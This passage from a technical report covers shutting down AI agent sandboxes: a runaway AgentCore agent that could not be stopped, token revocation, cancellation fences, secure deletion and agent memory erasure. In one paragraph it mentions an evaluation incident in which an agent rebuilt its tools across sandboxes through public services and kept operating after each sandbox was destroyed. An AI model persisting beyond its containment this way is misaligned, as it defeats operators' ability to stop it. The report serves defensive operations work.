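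The idle timer depends partly on the agent's own software. AgentCore regularly polls that software for its status and keeps the session alive if it returns "HealthyBusy". AWS's *Troubleshoot AgentCore Runtime* describes a bug with a similar effect, in which the software reports a new status change at every check, so the idle time never reaches the limit. Keeping busy sessions alive is useful for long test runs, but a looping or hijacked agent also looks busy. The lifetime limit is a better safeguard against such an agent because nothing inside the machine can reset it.

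### Issue 498: an agent that kept running

One user of AWS's AgentCore starter toolkit reported a failure to stop an agent (*Runaway Agent Issue*, issue 498 in the toolkit's GitHub repository). The agent ran in a loop for about 58 minutes and cost $72.67. It used Claude Code with a stop hook, a script that runs when the agent is about to finish. The script failed, and its error message went back to the agent as a new prompt. The agent answered the message and tried to finish, which triggered the script again.

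The user looked for a list of running sessions, but the available command listed only sessions in AgentCore's memory service. A request to stop the session returned an error saying it didn't exist or had already ended, but the agent was still calling its model. Deploying a new version didn't help either, because AgentCore waited for the agent to become idle. Shutdown had also stalled because AgentCore was trying to back up the session's disk before ending the processes. The agent kept writing to the disk, so the backup never finished. The agent repeatedly received the message "Write failed: waiting to be backed up" and replied "OK" or "Noted".

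The user finally ended the loop by changing the agent's role, the AWS identity that gave the agent its permissions, so that the role could no longer call a model. The change took effect in 30 to 60 seconds, and the agent's next call failed. The same change would have cut off every other session using that role, which the user considered unacceptable in production.

AWS's *Stop a running session* describes the stop request very differently, saying that it "instantly terminates" a session and suits sessions that have become unresponsive. The user concluded that the control plane had marked the session as ended while its machine kept running. The error alone doesn't prove this, because AWS returns the same error for any session ID it can't find, including a mistyped one. The backup messages are better evidence, since they suggest that a shutdown had begun and got stuck. They also fit AWS's account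 of persistent storage, in which the service saves any remaining changes before the microVM ends. Still, this is one user's report with the identifying details removed, and it doesn't show how often such a failure happens or how much of the 58 minutes came after the recorded end.

The loop cost about $1.25 a minute on average, so it would have cost about $600 by the eight-hour limit, assuming the stuck backup didn't delay that shutdown too. The user recommends limiting the number of turns an agent may take and setting an alarm for spending above $1 in five minutes. The alarm would probably have caught this loop before it cost $10. To control costs, AWS similarly advises slowing down heavy use in general but cutting off individual runaway sessions.

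Denying access to the model stopped this agent because every step of its loop needed the model. A script that the agent had already started would have kept running, with whatever other access it had.

### Fifty-three minutes of leftover access

Suppose the control plane gives a repair task a GitHub token that is valid for 60 minutes, and the task ends after 7. Even if the operator destroys the environment immediately, the token works for another 53 minutes unless somebody revokes it. An operator who runs 1,000 such tasks a day, spread evenly, and doesn't revoke the tokens would have about 37 unneeded tokens that still work at any moment (1,000 × 53 ÷ 1,440).

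Revocation, shorter expiry and tying the token to one machine all reduce this leftover access:

| Method | How long a stolen copy works after the task | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute expiry only | 53 minutes | The token outlives most short tasks |
| Revocation when the task ends | Until the service applies the revocation | The operator must know about every credential |
| 10-minute expiry | 3 minutes | Longer tasks need a renewal |
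| Token tied to one machine | It doesn't work on other machines | The original machine can still use it |

Revocation works best when the control plane issued the credential and kept a record of it. It can miss credentials that the agent obtained during the task, such as the refresh token that Azure SRE Agent saved to its disk. Some services also cache an earlier decision to allow access and keep applying it after revocation. The permission change in issue 498, for example, took up to a minute to take effect.

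Surapani and colleagues list several reasons to revoke an agent's access besides the end of its task: a cancelled workflow, a leaked credential, unusual patterns of calls, and a change to the agent's model or instructions. They recommend four states for an agent: registered, active, suspended and retired. This separates revoking access from deleting the agent's record, so an operator can revoke the credentials of an agent under investigation and keep the evidence of what it did.

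A short-lived token expires even if the control plane crashes before revoking it. But a 20-minute repair would outlast a 10-minute token, so the control plane could renew the token every few minutes, only for sessions it lists as active. If the user's account of issue 498 is right, this would have ended the loop soon after the control plane recorded the session's end, because the agent would have lost access to its model when its token expired.

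The service that issues a token can tie it to one machine by linking it to a private key there. Every request then needs a signature made with that key, so a copied token is useless on its own. The protection is strongest if the key is in hardware that doesn't release it. If the key is in ordinary memory, a malicious program can steal it along with the token, and a snapshot may preserve it. The receiving service also has to support these signatures. Tying the token to the machine wouldn't have helped in issue 498, because the original machine was the one still running.

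None of these methods undoes what a thief did during the seven minutes, so cutting the leftover time from 53 minutes to 3 mainly protects against the thief pushing code later or reading code that developers add after the task. An operator who uses a credential broker can also set the broker to refuse the task's placeholder, which works immediately even if GitHub is slow to cancel the real token.

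### Work that continues elsewhere

Zhu and Wang describe a worker program that serves two customers, A and B. Before it ends, A's task places a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside service. The operator then requests cancellation, gets a successful reply, revokes A's token and sees A's process exit. But the message is still in the queue, and the worker can act on it and turn the reservation into a purchase. If the operator shuts down the worker to prevent this, B's work stops too. Denying the whole role in issue 498 had the same kind of side effect.

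Their solution ends one task's authority and leaves everyone else's alone:

1. The cut: the control plane records that the task's authority has ended and issues nothing more under it.
2. The fence: each outside service starts refusing actions that depend on that authority.
3. Closure: each service goes through the task's unfinished items and finishes, cancels or accounts for every one. Shared work can continue only if another customer's permission is enough to justify it.
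4. Confirmation: the control plane checks that every service has reported and that every message one service sent has a matching receipt at another.

The last check matters because a message in transit appears in neither service's list of unfinished work. If a report is missing, the result is "indeterminate", and a timeout never counts as success.

Zhu and Wang tested the design in simulations without real outside services. An action the task had already scheduled still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that made the cut without a fence. Two runs with both a cut and a fence blocked it, as did a run with a restart and one with an outdated process. This supports their claim that revoking authority centrally isn't enough. But a developer can't make GitHub or a payment company install a fence, and a service with no way to check, block or time out old requests can't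 give the operator the needed confirmation.

*Stop Means Stop* (2026) finds a related fault in published agent frameworks, where a parallel part of a job can still act after a stop.

People who run agent tests have to decide when a task is over too, and their documentation rarely covers background work. Casheekar and Tangirala examined the public documents of ten test protocols, using sources available on 15 August 2026. None fully specified whether background work has to end before scoring:

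| Treatment of unfinished work | Protocols |
|---|---|
| Fully specified | None |
| Partly specified | SWE-bench, AgentCanary |
| Not reported | WebArena, WorkArena, OSWorld, TheAgentCompany, RE-Bench, Cybench |
| Not applicable, because the test has no such work | τ-bench, ToolSandbox |

By contrast, eight of the ten protocols fully specified what they reset or deliberately keep between runs. Casheekar and Tangirala chose them for variety, and one person did all the coding, so the counts don't describe agent tests in general. The private software behind a test may also handle background work that the documents don't mention.

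They also measured how unfinished work changes a score. In 150 replayed runs, an agent requested a write that a service applied 25 to 250 milliseconds later. Scoring the runs when the agent stopped marked all 150 as failures, although every write then succeeded. Waiting for the writes gave 150 successes. Cancelling them and checking that the cancellation had worked gave 150 failures that nothing could later reverse. When an agent's push has started a build, the operator of a repair can likewise wait for the build, or cancel it and check that it has stopped.

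Short-lived environments can even help an agent's work continue if the agent uses outside services to carry the work from one environment to the next. Casheekar and Tangirala cite an incident from July 2026, described by OpenAI and by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During an evaluation, an agent used public services and rebuilt its tools across several short-lived sandboxes, so destroying each sandbox on time didn't end the operation.

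Casheekar and Tangirala propose an open-effects record to track such effects. Whenever an action starts something that could outlast the run, the test software records the action, the service responsible, an identifier such as a job number, and the current status. The evaluator can later use the identifier to find out what happened. The record contains only what the software detects or the agent reports, so an empty record doesn't prove that nothing is still running.

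### How organisations retire agents

Surveys suggest that many organisations are slow to remove agents' access, though companies that sell access-management products sponsored all three surveys described here. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, collected 418 responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026. Token Security paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Only 21% of respondents had formal processes for decommissioning agents. The full report, *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), adds that 68% review agents' permissions but just 19% are highly confident that they fully retire their agents. Low confidence doesn't prove that agents kept their access, but 82% had discovered agents in the past year that they hadn't known about and so couldn't have retired.

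An earlier survey for Oasis Security, with 383 responses from August and September 2025, asked about AI identities, the accounts and credentials that AI systems use. It found that 78% of organisations lacked "documented and formally adopted policies" for creating or removing these identities. A company with a sound but unwritten routine would count among the 78%. The press release, the Cloud Security Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (2026), states the finding more broadly near the top, as 78% lacking policies for creating AI identities. Only 14% had fully automated both creation and removal.

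In the same survey, 24% of organisations took more than a day to replace or revoke a credential after a possible exposure. The 60-minute token in the example would expire before they revoked it, so short expiry times would help them more than revocation.

For *Global CISO Insights 2026*, the identity software company Okta surveyed 306 security executives, finalising the data in June 2026. Of these, 26% said they could revoke a rogue agent's access within minutes and 55% said within hours, though it's unclear whether the larger figure includes the smaller one. Another 5% said they couldn't identify or stop such agents. Among companies that rated their own controls as advanced, 50% said they could revoke access within minutes. All these figures are executives' estimates rather than results from timed drills.

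The surveys mostly concern agents that an organisation keeps for a long time. An operator that creates thousands of environments a day can't retire each one by hand, so its control plane has to retire them automatically and in a safe order.

### A safe order for teardown

The failures above suggest seven steps:

1. Refuse new work. The control plane closes the session ID, so a late request can't start another machine. This can otherwise happen without anyone intending it, because AWS's programming libraries normally retry a request that arrives while a session is shutting down.
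2. Revoke access. The control plane cancels every credential it issued for the task and tells any broker to refuse the placeholder. Copied tokens stop working, and the agent loses most of its power even if a later step fails.
3. Cut the network. This keeps programs from sending out data in their last seconds, including with a token that an attacker supplied and the operator doesn't know about.
4. Stop the processes. The control plane gives them a short time to finish and then ends them by force, so that no background program survives and no file changes while the operator is copying it.
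5. Save the permitted results. Software outside the environment copies only what the task was meant to produce. This preserves the finished work without keeping the whole disk, and any malicious files on it.
6. Delete the data, so that a later task or customer can't find the private repository.
7. Confirm each step, so that a failed one doesn't pass for a finished one.

The operator should cut the network without waiting for the revocation to take effect, because revocation can take a minute and a program can send out a lot of code in that time. The operator still needs to revoke the token, because cutting the network has no effect on a token that has already left the environment.

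Revoking access before saving the results prevents the agent from pushing its branch. In a normal repair, the agent pushes before teardown begins. If the operator has to stop the repair early, software on the host can save the unfinished changes with its own credential, much as Tracekit Box does with its patches.

Issue 498 shows why the processes should stop before the final save. According to the user, AgentCore saved first and stopped the processes afterward, so an agent that never stopped writing could prevent its own shutdown. Ending processes by force can leave a half-written file. A time limit, such as the 15 seconds AWS allows for termination, gives programs a chance to finish without letting a looping one delay the shutdown indefinitely.

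If the operator suspects an attack, it should pause after the fifth step, keep the disk as evidence, and leave the agent in the suspended state that Surapani and colleagues describe. Ordinary teardown can also take longer than expected. On the version of AgentCore that starts machines from snapshots, AWS may take up to eight hours to delete an old snapshot, because it lets sessions already running on that snapshot finish.

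For the final step, the operator needs evidence from somewhere other than the control plane's status list. It can check the model provider's logs for further calls, test that the old token is refused, and look up every unfinished job in the open-effects record. If the operator can't find out from an outside service whether a job has ended, the teardown record should list that job as unknown, and somebody should check it again later. Confirming that data is gone takes different evidence.

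## What counts as deletion, and who can check it?

Before anyone can confirm that the repair's private code is gone, they have to know where it went. The agent loaded the repository onto a disk and into memory, sent parts of it to a model, and pushed a branch. It may also have saved a summary of the job for next time. Destroying the environment removes few of these copies:

| Copy | Who controls it | Does destroying the environment remove it? |
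|---|---|---|
| Working memory | The cloud provider | Yes, if the provider clears it before another machine uses it |
| Local disk | The cloud provider | The customer loses access, but the data stays until something overwrites it or the provider destroys its key |
| Snapshots | Whoever owns the account that stores them | No |
| Attached volumes | The customer, or the provider for managed storage | Usually not |
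| Logs | The customer and the provider each keep some | No |
| Exported results, such as the branch | The repository's owner and anyone who has cloned it | No |
| The agent's long-term memory | The customer or a memory service | No |
| Graphics processor memory | Whoever runs the model | No, if the model runs elsewhere |
| The model provider's records | The model provider | No |

Customers keep some of these copies on purpose, such as those on attached file systems. AWS allows up to five such file systems per agent. According to AWS's *Execute code and analyze data using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter*, code running in Code Interpreter can also upload files of up to 5 GB to Amazon S3, which is enough for most repositories.

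Logs are easy to overlook when deleting an environment. When an application sends a command directly to an AgentCore Runtime machine, AWS copies the command, including any password in it, to the customer's log service. By default, the service keeps these entries until the customer deletes them.

Customers have the least control over the model provider's records. The agent sends the model whatever code it is working on, and the provider's terms determine how long it keeps the prompts and answers, unless a court overrides them. In May 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those from conversations that users had deleted, because publishers suing the company wanted them as evidence. The order didn't affect developers with a zero-retention agreement, because OpenAI stored no logs for them. OpenAI's duty to keep saving new logs ended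 that September.

### Clear, purge and destroy

In *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), Chandramouli and Hibbard set out the current guidance of NIST, the US standards agency. The document is Revision 2 of SP 800-88 and replaced a version from 2014. NIST defines sanitization as making access to data infeasible "for a given level of effort", so a method that stops a curious customer may not stop a laboratory. The public draft by Chandramouli and Hibbard, from July 2025, describes three methods:

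| Method | How it works | Whom it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwrites all the storage a user can reach, or resets the device | Someone using the device's normal interface |
| Purge | Uses special device commands, cryptographic erasure or, on some magnetic drives, a strong magnetic field | A state-of-the-art laboratory |
| Destroy | Burns, melts or otherwise ruins the device | A state-of-the-art laboratory, and anyone who wants to use the device again |

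Clearing can miss data because drives often have more storage than users can access. In the draft's example, a drive has 1,024 GB of storage but the user can access only 900 GB, so software that overwrites all 900 GB could leave up to 124 GB untouched. Flash drives also move data to spread the wear, so writing to the same address twice may not overwrite the first version.

Cloud customers can't choose freely among these methods because they have no access to the physical drive, which may also hold other customers' data. Nor will any provider destroy a drive after every twenty-minute repair. The draft concludes that cryptographic erasure may be the only workable way to purge cloud storage.

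The final version of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) refers readers to other standards for most technical details but keeps its own guidance on cryptographic erasure. According to the announcement, that guidance now covers more types of key, how to destroy them, and when an organisation may rely on keys managed outside the storage device. The last point matters in the cloud, where a separate service often manages the keys.

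The draft advises organisations to concentrate on storage that keeps its contents without power, but working memory also matters for short-lived environments. A cloud host may run for months while thousands of environments use the same memory chips, so the provider has to clear that memory between customers.

A customer can search a new session for a marker left in an old one, as in the test for resets. But this search uses the normal interface, so at best it shows that the provider cleared the data. It can't show whether a laboratory or the provider's own staff could still recover the data.

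### Cryptographic erasure, step by step

Cryptographic erasure makes data unreadable by destroying the key that decrypts it:

1. Before any data arrives, the service creates a random data key. It uses this key to encrypt everything it writes to the disk.
2. The service encrypts the data key with a second key, called a wrapping key, and stores the wrapping key somewhere else.
3. When the service copies the disk for a snapshot or backup, it copies the encrypted data.
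4. To delete the data, the service destroys every copy of the data key or of the wrapping key.
5. The encrypted data stays on the disk until something overwrites it, but nobody can read it.

The fourth step typically takes a fraction of a second, however large the disk is. It also works on forgotten backups, as long as they depend on the same key.

Destroying the encryption key doesn't erase everything if the service turned encryption on after storing data, because the older unencrypted data may still be on the drive. The method also fails if a copy of the key survives. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn about keys kept in backups or in escrow (held by a third party). If the environment encrypts its own disk, the data key is in its memory while it runs, so a memory snapshot also contains the key.

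An unencrypted copy elsewhere defeats the method even if the service destroys every key. In the repair, readable code could be in the pushed branch, a log entry and the model provider's records. The encryption also has to remain secure, because someone who has kept the encrypted disk could read it years later if researchers found a way to break the algorithm.

Customers also need to know who holds the encryption key. By default, AWS encrypts AgentCore Runtime's stored data with keys that AWS owns. Customers can't destroy those keys, so they have to rely on AWS to delete the data properly.

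### What AWS sanitizes and what it keeps

AWS promises to sanitize an AgentCore Runtime session's memory "to remove all session data" but doesn't name the method. Clearing the memory would be enough to protect the data from the next customer, because that customer can read the memory only through an ordinary machine. The promise doesn't cover files the customer chose to keep, which AWS stores for 14 days after the last activity.

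In 2025, when AgentCore was still in preview, AWS's documentation for two related tools made the same promise. For the code interpreter, AWS's *Session management* stated that AWS cleans up a session's data when the session ends, but it also listed a 30-day retention period for "session data". AWS listed the same period for its browser tool. Neither page defined "session data", and if it meant the user's files, the cleanup promise and the retention period would contradict each other.

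The 30 days may apply only to a record that the session took place. AWS's *GetCodeInterpreterSession* describes a request that returns a session's name, status, creation time, time limit and certificates. AWS could keep these details after deleting the files. A session's name might reveal something about a customer's plans, but it wouldn't reveal the private code. AWS hasn't confirmed this reading, and the 30-day period comes from preview documentation that may have changed. AWS's newer description of Runtime sessions doesn't mention one. A customer with sensitive data should ask AWS which data it keeps and for how long.

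AWS saves browser recordings, including network traffic and console logs, in a storage location specified when the browser tool was created. The customer has to delete this copy separately.

### Leaks through graphics processor memory

The graphics processor that runs the model also handles the private code, and it may serve many customers.

In 2014, researchers recovered traces of web pages from graphics memory that the processor's software hadn't cleared. In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a vulnerability that let one program read what another had left in a graphics processor's local memory, a small, fast area for intermediate results. On one AMD processor, each query to a language model with seven billion parameters leaked about 181 MB, enough to reconstruct the model's answer.

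LeftoverLocals affected some graphics processors from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. The researchers didn't find it on Nvidia's, which are the most common in data centres. Apple fixed the chips that were its newest at the time, Qualcomm and Imagination released patches, and AMD announced an optional mode to prevent the leak. An attacker needed to run a program on the same graphics processor, so a provider that never shares one between customers would have prevented the attack. Customers of a model provider usually can't check which processor handled their code or who used it next.

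### Agents that remember what a user deleted

An agent's long-term memory is hard to delete because the agent keeps rewriting it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists places where one item may leave copies: conversation logs, summaries, search indexes, lessons the agent has drawn, stores shared with other agents, and audit records. If the user deletes only the visible entry, the agent may still find the same information in another copy. Restoring an old snapshot can also bring back items the user deleted after it was taken, so the operator has to repeat those deletions.

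Lin and colleagues propose a standard called verified forgetting. The tester first lists the places, means of access and questions that the test will cover. The chance that a question exposes the deleted content must stay below a limit chosen in advance. To show with 95% confidence that the chance is below 1%, a tester would need to ask about 300 independent questions, none of which exposes the content. The result would apply only to the places and kinds of question on the list.

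*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can still reveal a secret after the record containing it is deleted. The researchers created two versions of each fictional user's profile. In one, the agent received a secret code and built a summary of its records before the researchers deleted the original record. In the other, the agent never received the code. The researchers then asked the agent one question, such as "What is my access code?" Because the versions were otherwise the same, any difference in the answers had to come from the deleted record.

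The main test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The table shows how often it revealed the exact secret, first for profiles like those used in development and then for new types of profile:

| How the records contained the secret | Familiar types | New types |
|---|---|---|
| In one record | 48 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
| Repeated or paraphrased in several records | 38 of 50 | 36 of 50 |
| With related clues | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
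| In parts, in separate records | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| All profiles | 136 of 200 | 128 of 200 |

Agents that had never received the secret didn't produce it in any of the 400 matching cases. Agents that kept only individual records, without a summary, didn't reveal it after deletion either, so the summary was the source of the leak.

These figures measure how well the model answered, not how much data survived. The benchmark builds each summary by joining the records word for word, so the summary still contained the deleted text even when Qwen failed to produce the secret. Those failures shouldn't count as successful deletions, because a stronger model might find the secret in the same summary.

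Searching the storage for the secret isn't enough either. In another experiment, the memory contained only the code's three parts and a public rule for combining them. Three models, Qwen, Mistral and Phi-3, reconstructed the code in 62–99% of cases. When the researchers removed one part, no model produced the whole code, but the models still revealed the other two parts in most cases.

Scoring errors can also hide a leak. In one test, the prompt asked for a different answer format from the one the scoring program expected, so Mistral and Phi-3 scored zero even though their replies contained the secret in 77 and 78 of 104 cases, respectively, on the familiar types of profile. A tester who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the deletion had worked.

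Saleh and colleagues stopped all the leaks they measured by deleting or rebuilding every summary that drew on the deleted record. But their software tracked exactly which records each summary used, which an ordinary agent may not do. The secrets were also artificial codes, so the results may not apply to a fact that an agent has paraphrased several times.

### Deleting everything derived from a message

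*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) extends cryptographic erasure to memories that a model has rewritten. Its system, Linera, gives each message its own key. When a model writes a summary, Linera calculates the summary's key from the keys of all the model's inputs. If the user deletes a message, Linera makes its key impossible to recover, so nobody can calculate the keys of summaries derived from that message, including summaries in backups that nobody has found.

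In the main test, Qwen2.5-7B wrote an agent's memories of ten long conversations that contained planted secrets. The researchers deleted the secrets, then gave an attacker every stored file and all the current keys. After ordinary deletion, the attacker recovered 70 of 71 secrets. When each memory had an unrelated key, the attacker still recovered 67, because destroying a message's key left the summary's key intact. With Linera, the attacker recovered none.

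Ameur and colleagues also found that the delete function in mem0, an open-source memory program, copies the deleted text into a history table. They had to change how mem0 stores its history before Linera could protect it.

Linera can delete far more than the user intended. If a user deletes a random share *p* of the messages, a memory based on *f* messages survives with a probability of about

$$(1-p)^f$$

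When the user deletes 1% of the messages, a memory based on 4 messages has a 96% chance of surviving, but one based on 150 has a 22% chance. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, deleting 1% erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions, but 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time. The agent's score on questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with whole-session summaries, and from 31.8 to 30.7 with four messages at a time. The agent can write new memories from the remaining messages, but this takes additional model calls.

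Linera can't delete facts the model learned in training, information the user repeated in another message, or copies that left the system before the request. In the repair, the pushed branch and the model provider's records would remain.

### What a signed teardown record can prove

An operator can record each step of a teardown, sign the record and add it to an append-only log. Each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so if someone alters or removes an entry, the later hashes no longer match. The operator could still rewrite the whole log, so it should regularly send the latest hash to an outside party.

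The signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed the record, and the hashes show that nobody has changed it since the outside party received a copy. Neither proves that the record is true, as the misleading signed record in Tracekit Box showed.

For the repair, a reader could check some entries independently, but every check has a limit:

| Entry in the record | What a reader can check | What remains unknown |
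|---|---|---|
| The operator revoked the GitHub token | GitHub refuses the token | What a thief did with it earlier |
| The operator deleted two snapshots | The storage service no longer lists them | Whether there was a third in another account |
| The key service destroyed the disk's key | The service refuses to decrypt with it | Whether someone copied the key earlier |
| The agent pushed one commit | The commit's hash matches the branch | Who has cloned the branch |
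| The model provider deleted its records | Usually nothing | Whether it did |

No record can prove that no copy of the code exists. Copying a file doesn't change the original, so the disk looks the same whether or not anyone copied it. To rule out copies, the operator would have to show that no code could leave the environment during the task. The operator can't show this for the repair, because the agent has to send code to both the model and GitHub.

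Chandramouli and Hibbard describe a similar limit for physical devices. They recommend a certificate for each sanitized device that gives its serial number, the method, the tool and the person responsible. But if an organisation loses track of devices before this stage, its certificates show only which devices it sanitized, not whether it sanitized them all. An operator of temporary environments can reduce this problem by recording every disk, snapshot and key when it is created. Anything with a creation entry but no deletion entry then needs attention.

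Some hardware security modules can provide better evidence about keys because they create a key internally and never release it. If such a module signs a statement that it has destroyed the wrapping key, a customer who trusts the module can conclude that data protected only by that key is unreadable. The customer still can't tell from the statement whether unencrypted copies exist.

### Keeping evidence without keeping the data

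A complete teardown also destroys evidence of what the agent did. If someone discovers a month later that the repair was sabotaged, investigators will want the file with the hostile instruction, the agent's commands and the model's replies. Singh and colleagues argue that any claim about what happened in a sandbox needs a preserved record of the run as well as a description of the sandbox. One missing file can make the record useless for a particular claim.

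But a retained log is another copy that a thief could steal or a court could demand. It may also contain personal data, because repositories often include developers' names and email addresses, and sometimes real customer records in test files. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances.

The EU AI Act will require some operators to keep logs, but these rules don't apply yet. The law firm Cooley reports that a regulation amending the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties for high-risk systems, including logging, were due to apply from August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in fields such as employment, education and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into certain regulated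 products. High-risk systems will have to record events automatically, and the companies that provide or use them will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably fall under these rules, but one that repairs failing tests usually wouldn't.

The AI Act and the GDPR conflict less than they may appear to. The right to erasure doesn't apply to data a company needs to meet a legal obligation or handle a legal claim. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs doesn't apply where data protection law provides otherwise. The Act also requires only a log of events, so it wouldn't justify keeping the repair's entire disk.

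A common compromise is to keep hashes and decisions but delete the content. For the repair, the operator could record who requested the job, what the control plane approved, which domains the agent contacted, the hash of each file it read, and the result of each teardown step. If investigators find a suspicious file in the repository's history, they can check its hash against the record to see whether the agent read that version. This works well for the repair because the repository's owner keeps the files anyway.

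Hashing works less well for short or predictable data. Ameur and colleagues use the example of a user whose door code is 74200. There are only 100,000 five-digit codes, so anyone with the hash could try them all almost instantly. A keyed hash, which nobody can calculate without a secret key, prevents this as long as the key stays secret. Even so, a hash linked to a person may count as personal data. Lin and colleagues likewise say that audit records should remain subject to the operator's deletion policy.

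Hashes also can't recover lost content, such as a hostile instruction from a web page that has since changed. An operator who needs that evidence can encrypt the content, give the key to a separate team, and destroy the key after a fixed period. This also works with an append-only log, because the encrypted entry can stay in place after it becomes unreadable. The operator should use a separate key for each task or person, to honour one person's deletion request without destroying the evidence about everyone else.
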